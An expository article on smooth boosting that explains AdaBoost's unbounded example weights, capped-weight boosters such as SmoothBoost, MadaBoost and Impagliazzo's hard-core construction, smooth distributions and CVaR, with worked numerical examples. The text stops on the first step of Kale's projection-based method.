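# Smooth boosting: capped example weights, noise tolerance and dense hard-core measures

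## Weak learners, reweighting, and how a few examples come to dominate

Boosting is a family of machine-learning methods that combine many barely accurate prediction rules into one accurate rule. A boosting algorithm runs a simple learning procedure repeatedly on the same examples, changing how much each example counts before each run. Smooth boosting caps how much any one example can count. The cap has roots in complexity theory and helps protect learning from corrupted data. The same arithmetic applies to a human or machine judge who sees selected cases instead of typical ones.

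### Weak and strong learners

*The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) introduces the setting with a spam filter. A programmer collects emails, labels each one as spam or not spam, and feeds the collection to a learning algorithm, which returns a rule for labelling emails. The rule's training error is the fraction of the collected emails that it labels wrongly. The programmer cares about the error on new cases, which is the probability that the rule mislabels a new email from the same source. A rule that simply memorised the collection would have a training error of zero but be useless on new emails.

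Finding a highly accurate spam rule is hard, but finding a poor one is easy. Schapire's example is to call an email spam if it contains the phrase "buy now". Most spam doesn't contain it, and still the rule does better than a coin flip. A weak learner is a procedure that reliably finds rules of this quality: given weighted examples, it returns a rule slightly better than guessing under those weights. A strong learner can bring the error as low as anyone asks, given enough examples and time. (Both may fail with a small probability, which the formal definitions keep track of.)

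The advantage of a rule, written γ, is the amount by which its weighted accuracy exceeds one half, so it depends on the weights as well as the rule. If 1,000 emails each have 0.1% of the weight and a rule labels 600 of them correctly, its accuracy is 0.6 and its advantage is 0.1. (Some papers use the "edge", which for yes/no rules is 2γ, so 0.2 here.) If weight then shifts from those 600 emails to the other 400 until each group holds half of the total, the same rule has an accuracy of 0.5 and no advantage.

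In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether anyone with a weak learner can build a strong one from it. Kearns gave a convincing argument against the natural approach, which is to run the weak learner many times and take a vote among the resulting rules. If the examples don't change, the learner may return the same rule every time, and a vote among a thousand copies of a rule that is 60% accurate is still only 60% accurate.

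Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that a weak learner can be turned into a strong one by changing the examples between runs. The construction trains one rule on the original distribution, a second on a distribution split equally between cases the first gets right and cases it gets wrong, and a third only on cases where the first two disagree. The three rules then take a majority vote. If each has an error of at most α on its own distribution, the vote has an error of at most 3α² − 2α³ on the original one. An error of 40% becomes at most 35.2%, a second layer of the same construction lowers the bound to about 28%, and further layers bring it as low as desired.

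The proof requires a weak learner that keeps its advantage on every distribution the construction produces. Kearns and Valiant had already shown that the equivalence fails if the learner only has to handle the uniform distribution, on which all inputs are equally likely. Under that distribution, a learner can do slightly better than guessing on monotone Boolean functions (yes/no functions in which switching an input from "no" to "yes" never turns the answer from "yes" to "no"), but no efficient learner reaches high accuracy on them. The weak learner's advantage therefore has to survive reweighting, and how extreme the reweighting gets matters a good deal.

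### AdaBoost

Schapire's construction served more as a proof than as a practical method. AdaBoost made boosting practical. Freund and Schapire presented it in a 1995 conference paper and gave the full version in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (1997). For a fixed collection of m examples, it runs as follows.

1. Give every example the weight 1/m.
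2. Run the weak learner on the weighted examples and measure the weighted error of the rule that comes back.
3. Multiply the weight of every example the rule got wrong by 1/(2 × error), and the weight of every example it got right by 1/(2 × (1 − error)). The weights still sum to 1.
4. Return to step 2, for as many rounds as planned.
5. Output a weighted majority vote of all the rules, in which each rule's vote counts for ln((1 − error)/error).

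With a weighted error of 0.4, step 3 multiplies the weights of the mistakes by 1.25 and those of the successes by about 0.83. This raises the mistakes' share of the total weight from 40% to exactly 50%. As Freund and Schapire note, the last rule then has no advantage over guessing, so a weak learner that must beat guessing cannot return it again. Step 5 gives more accurate rules larger votes. A rule with an error of 0.3 gets a vote of 0.85, about twice the 0.41 of a rule with an error of 0.4.

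If every rule has an advantage of at least γ, AdaBoost reaches a training error of ε within about ln(1/ε)/(2γ²) rounds. For γ = 0.1 and a target error of 1%, that is about 230 rounds. Cutting the target to 0.1% adds only about 115 more, because the count grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, whereas halving γ quadruples the count. AdaBoost doesn't need the value of γ in advance, a requirement that was a practical defect of Freund's earlier "boost-by-majority" algorithm, and it benefits from any round in which the weak learner's advantage exceeds γ.

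The argument behind the round count shows that AdaBoost is fast because examples it keeps missing can gain weight without limit. Suppose the weights are not rescaled to sum to 1, and each round multiplies the weights of the mistakes by √(0.6/0.4), about 1.22, and those of the successes by the inverse, about 0.82. The proportions between examples are the same as with rescaling, but the total weight now shrinks by a factor of 2√(0.4 × 0.6), about 0.98, every round. (In general the factor is √(1 − 4γ²), which is at most exp(−2γ²).) If the final vote gets an example wrong, at least as many rules missed it as got it right, so its weight is still at least the 1/m it started with. The total weight is therefore at least the training error, and since the total falls geometrically, the training error must fall with it.

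Freund and Schapire bounded the gap between training error and error on new cases. Their bound grows with the number of rounds and the richness of the class of weak rules, and shrinks as the collection gets larger. Read literally, it implies that a long run will overfit, or fit quirks of the collection that new cases don't share. Schapire's 2002 overview reports that this sometimes happens. But in several early experiments it did not, even over thousands of rounds, and the error on new cases sometimes kept falling after the training error had reached zero.

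### One bad example in a thousand

Suppose one of the 1,000 emails is obvious spam that somebody labeled as legitimate. Every sensible rule of thumb classifies it as spam, so AdaBoost counts each of those rules as wrong on it. If each round's weighted error is 0.4, the email's weight grows by a factor of 1.25 per round, and AdaBoost does not cap it.

| Rounds completed | Weight of the mislabelled email | Weight of an email that every rule gets right |
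|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.016% |
| 20 | 8.7% | 0.003% |
| 25 | 26% | 0.001% |

By round 25, the bad email weighs about 25,000 times as much as an easy one, and AdaBoost is only a tenth of the way through the 230 rounds in its guarantee. Freund and Schapire suggest drawing a fresh sample according to the weights for weak learners that cannot use weights directly. About 26% of such a sample would be copies of the bad email.

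The growth ends when the weak learner must reproduce the false label to maintain its guaranteed advantage. After 27 rounds the email would hold 41% of the weight, so any rule that disagrees with its false label would have a weighted error above the 0.4 that the guarantee allows.

One problem is that this demands more of the weak learner. After 25 rounds, a rule that still calls the bad email spam gets 26% of the weight wrong, so it must get about 82% of the remaining weight right to reach an overall accuracy of 0.6. The fact that a procedure finds 60% accurate rules on ordinary mail gives no reason to expect that it can do this. Freund and Schapire expected errors to rise as the weightings drift away from the original distribution. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024), in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting*, call this one of the two main drawbacks of boosting. They point out that even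 someone who cares about a single, known distribution needs a weak learner that succeeds on all distributions, because there is no guarantee that the booster's distributions will resemble the original.

Their other drawback is poor tolerance of noise, as the same numbers show. A rule that accepts the false label gets credit for 26% of the weight from that one email. It can then reach a weighted accuracy of 0.6, an apparent advantage of 0.1, while getting only about 46% of the weight on the 999 correctly labeled emails right, which is worse than a coin flip. Using a weak learner built to withstand some bad data doesn't help much. Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, considers one that works as long as no more than 10% of its input is corrupt. Only 0.1% of the collection here is corrupt, yet after 21 rounds the false label carries more than 10% of the weight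 in the weak learner's input. Thomas Dietterich, whose experiments showed AdaBoost doing badly on noisy data, suggested this kind of overweighting as the cause.

The illustration is a deliberately bad case. Real weak rules don't all miss the same email every time, and one correct answer leaves its weight a third lower than another miss would have. Still, decent rules tend to keep missing an example whose label contradicts the general pattern, and AdaBoost cannot tell a hard example from a mislabeled one.

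### From Impagliazzo to SmoothBoost

Schapire ended his 1990 paper by asking whether his construction could cope with noise. Capped weights, which later supplied part of an answer, appeared in 1995 in a paper by Russell Impagliazzo on circuit complexity rather than learning. He considered functions that small circuits (networks of logic gates) cannot compute without erring on some modest fraction of inputs, and proved that each has a sizeable set of inputs on which all circuits below a certain smaller size do barely better than guessing. To prove this, he assumed that no such set exists. He then repeatedly reweighted the inputs, took a circuit that does slightly better than guessing under each weighting, and combined these circuits by majority vote into one more accurate than the function's hardness allows. Every weight stays between 0 and 1, and the procedure stops once the average weight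 falls below a set level. In *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets* (1999), Klivans and Servedio pointed out that this procedure is a boosting algorithm if it starts from equal weights.

Machine-learning researchers were meanwhile trying to fix AdaBoost directly. Freund's BrownBoost (1999) uses a gentler weighting scheme but has to solve a differential equation in every round, and Servedio could not tell from its analysis whether its weights stay under a cap. A year later, Watanabe and Domingo proposed a much simpler fix in *MadaBoost*. They blamed AdaBoost's problems on the "uncontrolled growth of the weights", and their only change was to stop any example's weight, before rescaling, from rising above its starting value. Their proof covers only a still milder version of the algorithm, and it assumes that the weak learner's advantage never increases from one round to the next. They considered this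 assumption natural because the problem gets harder as boosting proceeds.

Servedio presented SmoothBoost at a conference in 2001 and published the journal version in 2003. The algorithm combines a cap like Impagliazzo's with multiplicative updates like AdaBoost's, and Servedio proved that it can learn from maliciously corrupted data. Blanc and colleagues credit Servedio's paper with formalising smooth boosting, and trace earlier explorations of the idea to Freund in 1995, Jeffrey Jackson in 1997 and MadaBoost.

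Capping the weights slows the proved rate of progress considerably. The table compares the bounds, using Servedio's figures for the three capped algorithms.

| Algorithm | Proved bound on rounds | With ε = 1% and γ = 0.1 | Caps the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost (1995) | ln(1/ε)/(2γ²) | about 230 | no |
| Impagliazzo's construction (1995) | order of 1/(ε²γ²) | 1,000,000 times a constant | yes |
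| MadaBoost (2000) | 2/(εγ²) | 20,000 | yes |
| SmoothBoost (2001) | 2/(εγ²√(1 − γ)) | about 21,000 | yes |

These are worst-case guarantees, and the gap may be much smaller in practice. In Domingo and Watanabe's experiments, MadaBoost boosted about as well as AdaBoost. They expected similar speed at least in the first several rounds, while the cap still removes little weight.

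## What it means for a weighting to be smooth

Impagliazzo's construction, MadaBoost and SmoothBoost all cap the weight of each example. Servedio states the cap using Impagliazzo's terms. A measure is a function M that gives each of m examples a weight between 0 and 1. The weights need not sum to 1. Their average, written κ, is the density of the measure, so the total weight is κm. Dividing every weight by the total gives the induced probability distribution, D(x) = M(x)/(κm).

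Suppose 300 of the 1,000 emails have weight 1, another 400 have weight 0.5, and the last 300 have weight 0. The total weight is 500, so the density is 50%. In the induced distribution, each email in the first group has probability 0.2%, each in the second has 0.1%, and each in the third has 0.

High density also makes sampling from the induced distribution efficient, as Bun, Carmosino and Sorrell (2020) note in *Efficient, Noise-Tolerant, and Private Learning via Boosting*. The sampler picks an email uniformly at random, keeps it with probability M(x), and otherwise puts it back and tries again. Each try succeeds with probability κ, so a draw takes 1/κ tries on average, which is two in the example above and 100 at a density of 1%.

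Fractional weights can come from probability forecasts. In *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, Noarov and Roth (2026) weight each case by the probability that a forecaster gave to the wrong answer. A spam email that the forecaster called spam with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1. The density of this measure equals the expected error rate when labels are drawn at random with the forecast probabilities. If that rate is 5%, no case has more than 20 times its equal share of the induced distribution.

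### Dense measures and capped distributions

A distribution over m examples is smooth with density κ if every example has probability at most 1/(κm), which is 1/κ times the uniform probability. Dense measures and capped distributions are equivalent, and the proof is short.

- **From measure to distribution.** Every weight M(x) is at most 1 and the total is κm, so every D(x) = M(x)/(κm) is at most 1/(κm). A measure denser than κ satisfies a tighter cap, and so this one as well.
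- **From distribution to measure.** Take any D that obeys the cap and set M(x) = κm × D(x). The cap keeps every M(x) between 0 and 1. The probabilities sum to 1, so the weights sum to κm and the density is exactly κ. Dividing by the total gives D back.

Several measures can induce the same distribution. A weight of 0.01 on every email has a density of only 1%, but it induces the uniform distribution, which satisfies the tightest possible cap. A measure's density is therefore a lower bound on the smoothness of the distribution it induces. The largest κ for which a distribution is smooth is 1/(m × its largest probability). After 25 rounds of AdaBoost in the earlier illustration, one mislabelled email held 26% of the weight, so the largest κ was about 0.4%, which is slightly less smooth than a uniform distribution over four emails.

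Papers define the smoothness parameter differently. Blanc and colleagues call a distribution κ-smooth if no probability exceeds κ/m, where κ is at least 1, so a distribution with a density of 10% is 10-smooth. *QuantumBoost* (Abbas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the same distribution 0.1-smooth.

The word "smooth" also has unrelated uses. A smooth function is one whose value or slope changes gradually from point to point, whereas a smooth distribution can give one email the maximum weight and a nearly identical email none. Label smoothing changes the labels, not the weights, so that a classifier is trained towards, say, 90% confidence in the right answer instead of 100%.

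### Mixtures of sets

Suppose κm is a whole number K. The simplest smooth distributions are uniform over K examples, so each of those examples has probability 1/K, which is the cap. Every other smooth distribution is a mixture of these. We can sample from it by drawing a K-element set at random, with suitable probabilities, and then drawing an example uniformly from that set.

A distribution that gives four emails probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 is smooth with κ = 50% and K = 2, because no probability exceeds 0.5. We can reproduce it by choosing the pair {1, 2} with probability 0.4 and each of the pairs {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3} with probability 0.2, then tossing a fair coin to pick one email from the pair. Email 1 is in the chosen pair 80% of the time and is picked in half of those cases, so its probability is 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the other three.

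The thesis *Applications of Derandomization Theory in Coding* (2011) gives the general proof, which is geometric. The distributions that obey the cap form a polytope, a flat-sided shape in m dimensions, and every point of a polytope is a mixture of its corners. If two examples both have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1/K, one can shift a small amount of probability between them, in either direction, without breaking the cap. The original distribution is the midpoint of the two shifted distributions, so it is not a corner. A corner therefore has at most one probability strictly between 0 and 1/K. Its other probabilities are all 0 or 1/K and the total is 1, so the remaining one must also be 0 or 1/K.

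The thesis is about extracting clean random bits from imperfect sources, and it expresses the cap in terms of min-entropy. A smooth distribution has a min-entropy of at least log₂(κm) bits.

If κm is not a whole number, each corner has as many examples at the cap as will fit, one example with the remaining probability, and zeros elsewhere, as *Boosting as Frank-Wolfe* (2022) describes. With κm = 2.5, the cap is 0.4 and a corner's nonzero probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

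### How much weight a small set can get

Any set that holds a fraction β of the examples has βm members, each with a probability of at most 1/(κm), so **the set gets at most β/κ of the weight**. The bound is trivial when β/κ exceeds 1, since no set can get more than all of the weight. The table gives the bound for ten emails out of 1,000 (β = 1%).

| Density κ | Most weight on one email | Most weight on the ten emails |
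|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 100% |

The bound is exact whenever β is at most κ, because a smooth distribution can put every member of the set at the cap and spread the remaining weight over the other examples. If the ten emails are corrupted, the last column is the largest share of bad data that a weak learner can receive.

The same reasoning applies to average loss. If a rule's loss is nonnegative on every example and averages L, its average loss under a smooth distribution is at most L/κ.

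The cap does not give any example a minimum weight. Applying the inequality to the examples outside a set shows that the set gets at least 1 − (1 − β)/κ of the weight. With κ = 50%, a set of 900 emails out of 1,000 gets at least 80% of the weight. With κ = 10%, it may get none, since the other 100 emails can hold all the weight.

### Between the average case and the worst case

The general definition replaces the equal shares with a reference distribution μ. A distribution ν is smooth with density κ relative to μ if ν(A) ≤ μ(A)/κ for every set A. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) defines smoothness by this inequality, with a uniform μ. For m equally likely examples, the inequality is equivalent to the cap. Applied to a single example, it limits the weight to 1/(κm). Conversely, adding up the capped weights in a set that contains a fraction β of the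 examples gives at most β/κ, which is the inequality for that set.

In the average case, κ = 1, no set can have more weight under ν than under μ. No set can have less either, because its complement would then have more, so ν equals μ. As κ falls, ν can move further from μ. On m equally likely examples, the worst case is κ = 1/m, where the cap no longer matters and one example may hold all the weight. The cap also limits relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Relative entropy is the average, under ν, of the logarithm of ν's probability divided by μ's. That ratio never exceeds 1/κ, so the relative entropy is at most ln(1/κ), as *Boosting as Frank-Wolfe* also shows when μ is uniform. This bound is 0 at κ = 1, about 2.3 at κ = 10%, and about 6.9 for 1,000 equally likely emails without a cap.

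Requiring smoothness can make an unlearnable problem learnable. In online learning, examples arrive one at a time and an adversary may choose them. Suppose the learner must say whether each number lies above a hidden cutoff between 0 and 1. An unrestricted adversary can always pick a number between the largest one known to be below the cutoff and the smallest one known to be above it, so the learner has to guess every time. Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, cite such threshold rules as a simple class that cannot be learned against an unrestricted adversary. If the adversary must instead draw each number from a distribution that is smooth relative to the uniform one, the number falls in a gap of width β with probability at most β/κ, so the learner has to guess less often as the gap narrows.

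Liu and Roy study forecasters that announce probabilities without knowing μ. When the true forecasting rule is one of N candidates, they bound the forecaster's extra loss over T rounds by roughly √(T × ln N/κ), ignoring slower-growing factors. Lowering κ from 100% to 1% multiplies this bound by ten. They also prove that, for some classes of rules, not knowing μ unavoidably increases the loss.

This line of work has its roots in smoothed analysis, which is easy to confuse with smooth boosting. In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses an input to an algorithm, a little random noise is added, and the algorithm's performance is averaged over the noise. The noise caps the density of the resulting distribution. If it spreads a chosen number evenly over an interval of width 0.1 inside [0, 1], the result is smooth with κ = 10% relative to the uniform distribution. *Online Learning of Pure States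 is as Hard as Mixed States* (2025), which concerns the prediction of quantum measurements, introduces the density cap as an application of "smooth analysis". Smooth distributions can also arise without noise. For example, the uniform distribution over 100 hand-picked emails out of 1,000 is smooth with κ = 10%.

### The worst smooth distribution

An adversary who knows the loss on every example can find the smooth distribution with the highest average loss by giving the example with the highest loss as much weight as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on. The weight runs out after κm examples, so the worst smooth distribution yields the average loss over the worst κ fraction of the examples. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, define it as this maximum over capped weights.

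Suppose that, out of 1,000 emails, misfiling costs $50 each for ten, $10 each for ninety, and nothing for the rest. The ordinary average cost is $1.40. The worst smooth distribution raises it to $2.80 at κ = 50% and $14 at κ = 10%, and both figures equal the ordinary average divided by κ. At κ = 1%, the worst average is $50 rather than the $140 that dividing by κ would give, because no email costs more than $50.

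When the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, CVaR equals the error rate divided by κ, capped at 1. A rule that is right on 90% of the examples is therefore wrong on all of the worst 10%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that, among rules that always give the same answer to the same input, the one with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest CVaR, so training on the worst cases cannot lower CVaR any further.

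They avoid this by randomising. They imagine five models, each 90% accurate, with at least four of the five right on every example. Picking one of the models at random for each example still gives the right answer 90% of the time, but the chance of a mistake is at most 20% on any example, so the CVaR at κ = 10% falls from 1 to 0.2. A majority vote among the same five models would make no mistakes, which is the kind of gain boosting aims for.

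### Hard cases for the definition

Even when each example's weight is capped, a group of examples can take all the weight. If 100 of the 1,000 emails come from one branch office, the uniform distribution over those 100 is smooth with κ = 10%. Each of them has only 1% of the weight, but the weak learner receives only mail from that office. The inequality does not limit the group's weight here because β/κ is already 1. Preventing this would require capping the group's total weight as well, which requires knowing in advance which groups matter.

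The same freedom is useful for someone who wants a guarantee for every group. Zhai and colleagues distinguish methods that work with predefined groups from methods for groups that are unrecorded or hard to define. CVaR is one of the latter. The uniform distribution over any group that makes up at least a fraction κ of the data is smooth, so a low CVaR means a low average loss on every such group, even if nobody has identified it.

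The limit on an email's weight depends on whether its copies count as separate examples. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 entries are copies of the same email. With κ = 10%, each copy can hold 1% of the weight, so the email can hold 50%. If someone first merges the copies and then applies the same κ to the 951 distinct emails, the email's limit is about 1.05%. The limits differ because the email makes up 5% of the original collection but only about 0.1% of the merged list. Merging preserves smoothness if the copies' shares are added together in both the weighting and the reference. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022) proves the general result that applying the same mapping of examples to both distributions preserves smoothness. Fifty reworded versions of one email still count as fifty examples, because smoothness does not depend on how similar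 the examples are.

With a non-uniform reference, the cap on a single example is μ(x)/κ, so common examples have higher caps than rare ones. An email that makes up 10% of the reference may hold all of the weight when κ = 10%. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) uses a reference that gives one point a probability of κ, so that point can hold all of the weight, and spreads the rest evenly over other points. The paper shows that some smooth adversary can then make any learner err at least once in 24 rounds on average, over a number of rounds that grows roughly as 1/κ.

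An example that the reference μ never produces has a weight limit of zero. A distribution that matches μ except for 0.1% of its weight on a new kind of email is therefore not smooth for any κ, although the two are almost the same. The uniform distribution over half of the emails differs from μ far more, but it is smooth with κ = 50%. The cap limits the ratio between the two distributions, which can be infinite even when they differ little overall. This matters for a judge who may face questions unlike any in the reference.

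A limit per example means nothing on an infinite domain such as [0, 1], where every single number has probability zero under the uniform distribution. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) therefore puts the condition on densities. Any set with probability zero under μ must also have probability zero under ν, and the density of ν relative to μ (the Radon–Nikodym derivative) must be at most 1/κ in the notation used here. For example, if μ is uniform on [0, 1], the uniform distribution on an interval of length 0.1 has a density of 10 there, so κ = 10%. A density of 2x, which rises from 0 to 2, gives κ = 50%.

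Some mild-looking distributions fail this test for every κ above zero. For example, the density 1/(2√x) on [0, 1] puts only 10% of its weight on the first 1% of the interval, but it grows without limit near zero. The interval from 0 to t has weight √t, which exceeds t/κ whenever t is below κ².

If an infinite source gives every single email probability zero, a fixed collection of m emails also has probability zero, so no weighting of the collection is smooth relative to the source, not even equal weights. A boosting algorithm that runs on a fixed collection therefore caps the weights relative to that collection. Extending its results to new emails takes a separate argument, such as Freund and Schapire's bound on the gap between training error and error on new cases.

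## SmoothBoost and other boosters that keep the cap

SmoothBoost needs m labelled examples, a weak learner with a known advantage γ, and two settings the user picks. The first, κ, is both the density that sets the cap and the error rate the user will accept. The second, θ, is the margin the final vote should exceed on nearly every example, and must lie between 0 and γ. A margin measures how strongly the vote favours the right label, from −1 to 1. With yes/no rules, a margin of 0.2 means that 60% of the votes are right and 40% wrong.

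Servedio codes the labels as +1 and −1 (say, spam and legitimate). A weak rule h returns a number between −1 and 1 for each email x. If y is the email's label, the product y × h(x) is 1 for a fully confident right answer and −1 for a fully confident wrong one. An unsure rule can return a number in between, so returning 0.3 on a spam email gives a product of 0.3.

### The algorithm, line by line

For each example, SmoothBoost stores a weight, M, and a running score, N, of how well the rules so far have done on it.

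1. Set N = 0 and M = 1 for every example.
2. Compute the density of the weights. If it is below κ, go to step 7.
3. Divide the weights by their total to get a distribution, and run the weak learner on it to get a rule h.
4. Add y × h(x) − θ to each example's N.
5. Set each example's weight to 1 if its N is negative, and to (1 − γ)^(N/2) otherwise.
6. Return to step 2.
7. Average all the rules. The sign of the average is the predicted label.

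SmoothBoost sets each example's weight from N, the total amount by which the rules have beaten the target margin on that example. If N is negative, the weight is 1, however large the shortfall. If N is positive, the weight shrinks geometrically as N grows. All rules count equally in the final vote, whereas AdaBoost gives more accurate rules larger votes.

Suppose γ = 0.1 and the first rule labels 600 of 1,000 emails correctly. We set θ = γ/(2 + γ), as Servedio does in the main proof, so θ is about 0.048.

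| First answer | N after the round | Weight after the round |
|---|---|---|
| right | 1 − 0.048 = 0.952 | 0.9^0.476 = 0.951 |
| wrong | −1 − 0.048 = −1.048 | 1 |

The total weight is now 970.6, so the density has fallen from 100% to about 97%. The examples that the first rule got wrong now hold 41.2% of the weight, up from 40%. One round of AdaBoost would have raised their share to 50%. The first rule's accuracy under the new weights is 58.8%, just below the 60% that the weak learner guarantees, so the learner cannot return that rule again in the next round. If the first rule had started with an accuracy of 65%, it would still have met the guarantee under the new weights.

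Each miss lowers an email's N, and later right answers must bring N back above zero before the email's weight drops. For example, ten misses take N to about −10.5, eleven right answers bring it back to zero, and the twelfth lowers the weight. An email therefore keeps the full weight of 1 until the rules have been right on it in more than about 52.4% of the rounds.

The mislabelled email from the earlier illustration keeps a weight of 1 throughout, because every sensible rule disagrees with its label. With κ = 20%, its share of the distribution cannot exceed 1/(0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%. Under AdaBoost, its share was 26% after 25 rounds.

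### Why the cap and the error bound hold

Both guarantees have short proofs.

- **Every distribution is smooth.** The weak learner runs only while the density is at least κ, and no weight exceeds 1. As shown earlier, such a measure never gives an example a probability above 1/(κm).
- **At the stop, fewer than a fraction κ of the examples have a margin of θ or less.** After T rounds, an example's N equals T × (margin − θ), because the margin is the average of y × h(x) over the rounds. If the margin is at most θ, then N is at most zero and the weight is exactly 1. The number of such examples is therefore at most the total weight, which is below κm when the algorithm stops.

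With κ = 20%, fewer than 200 of the 1,000 emails end with a margin of 0.048 or less. The vote classifies all the others correctly, so its training error is below 20%.

The measure that triggers the stop has a density below κ, but the weak learner never runs on it. Neither proof uses the weak learner's advantage, which is needed only to show that the algorithm stops. If the learner does no better than guessing, SmoothBoost may run forever, but its example weights will not exceed the cap.

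In SmoothBoost, κ sets both the target error and the cap on example weights, so a user who wants a lower error has to accept a looser cap. Proving that no booster can reach the same error under a tighter cap takes a separate argument.

### How many rounds SmoothBoost needs

Servedio proves that, with θ = γ/(2 + γ), the number of rounds T is less than 2/(κγ²√(1 − γ)). The proof bounds a sum, G, from below and from above. G is the total weight of the emails that each round's rule gets right minus the total weight of those it gets wrong, added up over all rounds. Q is the total of all the weights over all rounds. In symbols, G is the sum of M × y × h(x) over examples and rounds. This formula also covers rules that give answers between −1 and 1.

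A rule with advantage γ is right on at least a fraction 1/2 + γ of the round's weight and wrong on at most 1/2 − γ. The difference is at least 2γ times the round's weight, which gives the lower bound G ≥ 2γQ.

To get the upper bound, we write each y × h(x) as the change in that email's N plus θ. The θ terms add up to θQ over the whole run. Each email's N traces a path that rises with right answers and falls with wrong ones. Each stretch of the path contributes its change in height multiplied by the email's weight at the time.

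Whenever the path rises through some range of heights and also falls through it, the two stretches nearly cancel. They would cancel exactly if the weights were equal. The two rounds in each pair start with values of N at most 2 apart, so the smaller weight is at least 1 − γ times the larger. Servedio shows that the remainders from all these pairs total at most γ − θ times the email's total weight.

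Some rising stretches may remain unpaired. They take N from zero to its final height and cover each level only once. The weight falls geometrically as N rises, so these stretches contribute less than 2/(γ√(1 − γ)) per email, no matter how long the run lasts. For γ = 0.1 this is about 21. If N ends below zero, the unpaired stretches all fall and only lower the sum.

Adding the parts gives G < γQ + 2m/(γ√(1 − γ)). G is also at least 2γQ, so γQ is less than 2m/(γ√(1 − γ)). Every round's total weight is at least κm, so Q is at least κmT. Substituting this gives the bound on T.

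For κ = 20% and γ = 0.1, the bound is about 1,054 rounds, compared with about 81 for AdaBoost to reach the same training error. The factor 1/κ comes from the last step of the proof, where a round with total weight κm is only guaranteed to use up an amount proportional to κ. AdaBoost's total weight instead shrinks by a fixed percentage every round, so the gap widens quickly as κ falls.

A user who doesn't need a margin can set θ = 0. Servedio reports that this lowers the bound to roughly 4/(3κγ²), or about 667 rounds here.

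The bound covers the worst case. Suppose instead that each rule is 60% accurate and the mistakes are spread evenly, so that 60% of the rules classify each email correctly. Each N then rises by about 0.152 per round on average, and the density falls below 20% after about 200 rounds. The vote becomes accurate long before that, but SmoothBoost keeps running because its stopping rule depends on the density. One could stop as soon as the measured training error is low enough, which would preserve the cap but lose the guarantee of a positive margin.

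### Impagliazzo's update and MadaBoost

Impagliazzo's 1995 procedure, which Klivans and Servedio write as an algorithm, has the same outline. For each input, N is the number of right answers so far minus the number of wrong ones. The weight is 1 if N is zero or negative, and 1 − κγN if N is positive, until it reaches 0 at N = 1/(κγ). Any input that the majority vote gets wrong has weight 1, so by the same counting argument, once the density falls below κ, the error is below κ too.

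Impagliazzo's booster lowers a weight by subtracting a fixed amount for each right answer, and that amount shrinks with κ, while SmoothBoost multiplies the weight by a factor that doesn't depend on κ. The table shows the weight of one email, starting from 1 and before any rescaling, when γ = 0.1 and every rule has a weighted error of exactly 0.4.

| Answers on the email | AdaBoost | MadaBoost | SmoothBoost | Impagliazzo, κ = 20% | Impagliazzo, κ = 1% |
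|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 10 right | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 50 right | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 wrong | 7.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At κ = 1%, fifty right answers in a row lower an email's weight by only 5% under Impagliazzo's rule. This slow decline is why the proved bound on rounds grows with 1/κ² rather than 1/κ. Servedio adds that Impagliazzo's analysis covers only yes/no rules and doesn't appear to give the final vote a large margin. SmoothBoost allows rules that give answers between yes and no, and it gives the final vote a large margin, because Servedio's method for learning from corrupted data needs both.

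MadaBoost matches AdaBoost's column until an email's weight would exceed its starting value of 1. Like SmoothBoost, it keeps track of what the cap cuts off. It stores the uncapped product of all the factors so far and uses the smaller of that product and 1 as the weight. After ten misses the product is 7.6, and it takes ten correct predictions to bring the product back to 1, after which the weight can start to fall.

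This makes progress difficult to measure, because an email at the cap may have the same weight before and after a round. Watanabe and Domingo solve this with a second, imaginary weight for each email. It equals the real weight for emails below the cap, and for the others it is the real weight plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the uncapped product. The imaginary total starts at 1, never falls below the real total, and drops in each round by at least γ²/2 times the real total. While the real total is at least a fraction κ of its starting value, each round therefore lowers the imaginary total by at least κγ²/2. There can be at most 2/(κγ²) such rounds, or 1,000 for κ = 20% and γ = 0.1.

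In this example, the milder variant that this proof covers multiplies the weight by about 0.90 after a right answer, instead of 0.82. The proof assumes that the weak learner's advantage never rises from one round to the next. If it does rise, Watanabe and Domingo suggest using the previous, lower value. The guarantee then holds, but the booster gains nothing from an unusually good rule.

They had a practical reason for the cap besides noise. A booster can apply the keep-or-reject sampling described earlier to fresh examples from the source instead of reweighting a fixed collection. Every email that the current vote gets wrong has a weight of 1, so the average weight is also an upper bound on the vote's error. A long wait for an acceptable example therefore means the vote is already accurate, and the booster can stop. AdaBoost's weights can exceed 1, and scaling them down to use them as probabilities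 may make the wait exponentially long in 1/γ.

### Projecting back to the required density

SmoothBoost and MadaBoost stop once the density has fallen from 100% to κ. *Boosting and hard-core set constructions* (Kale, 2007) instead pushes the distribution back under the cap after every update. The idea came from Manfred Warmuth and Dima Kuzmin, who had used it in online learning. This reduces the number of rounds to the order of ln(1/κ)/γ², as for AdaBoost. Two years later, *The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections* (Barak, Hardt and Kale) extended the method to domains too large to list.

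1. Give every example the weight κ.
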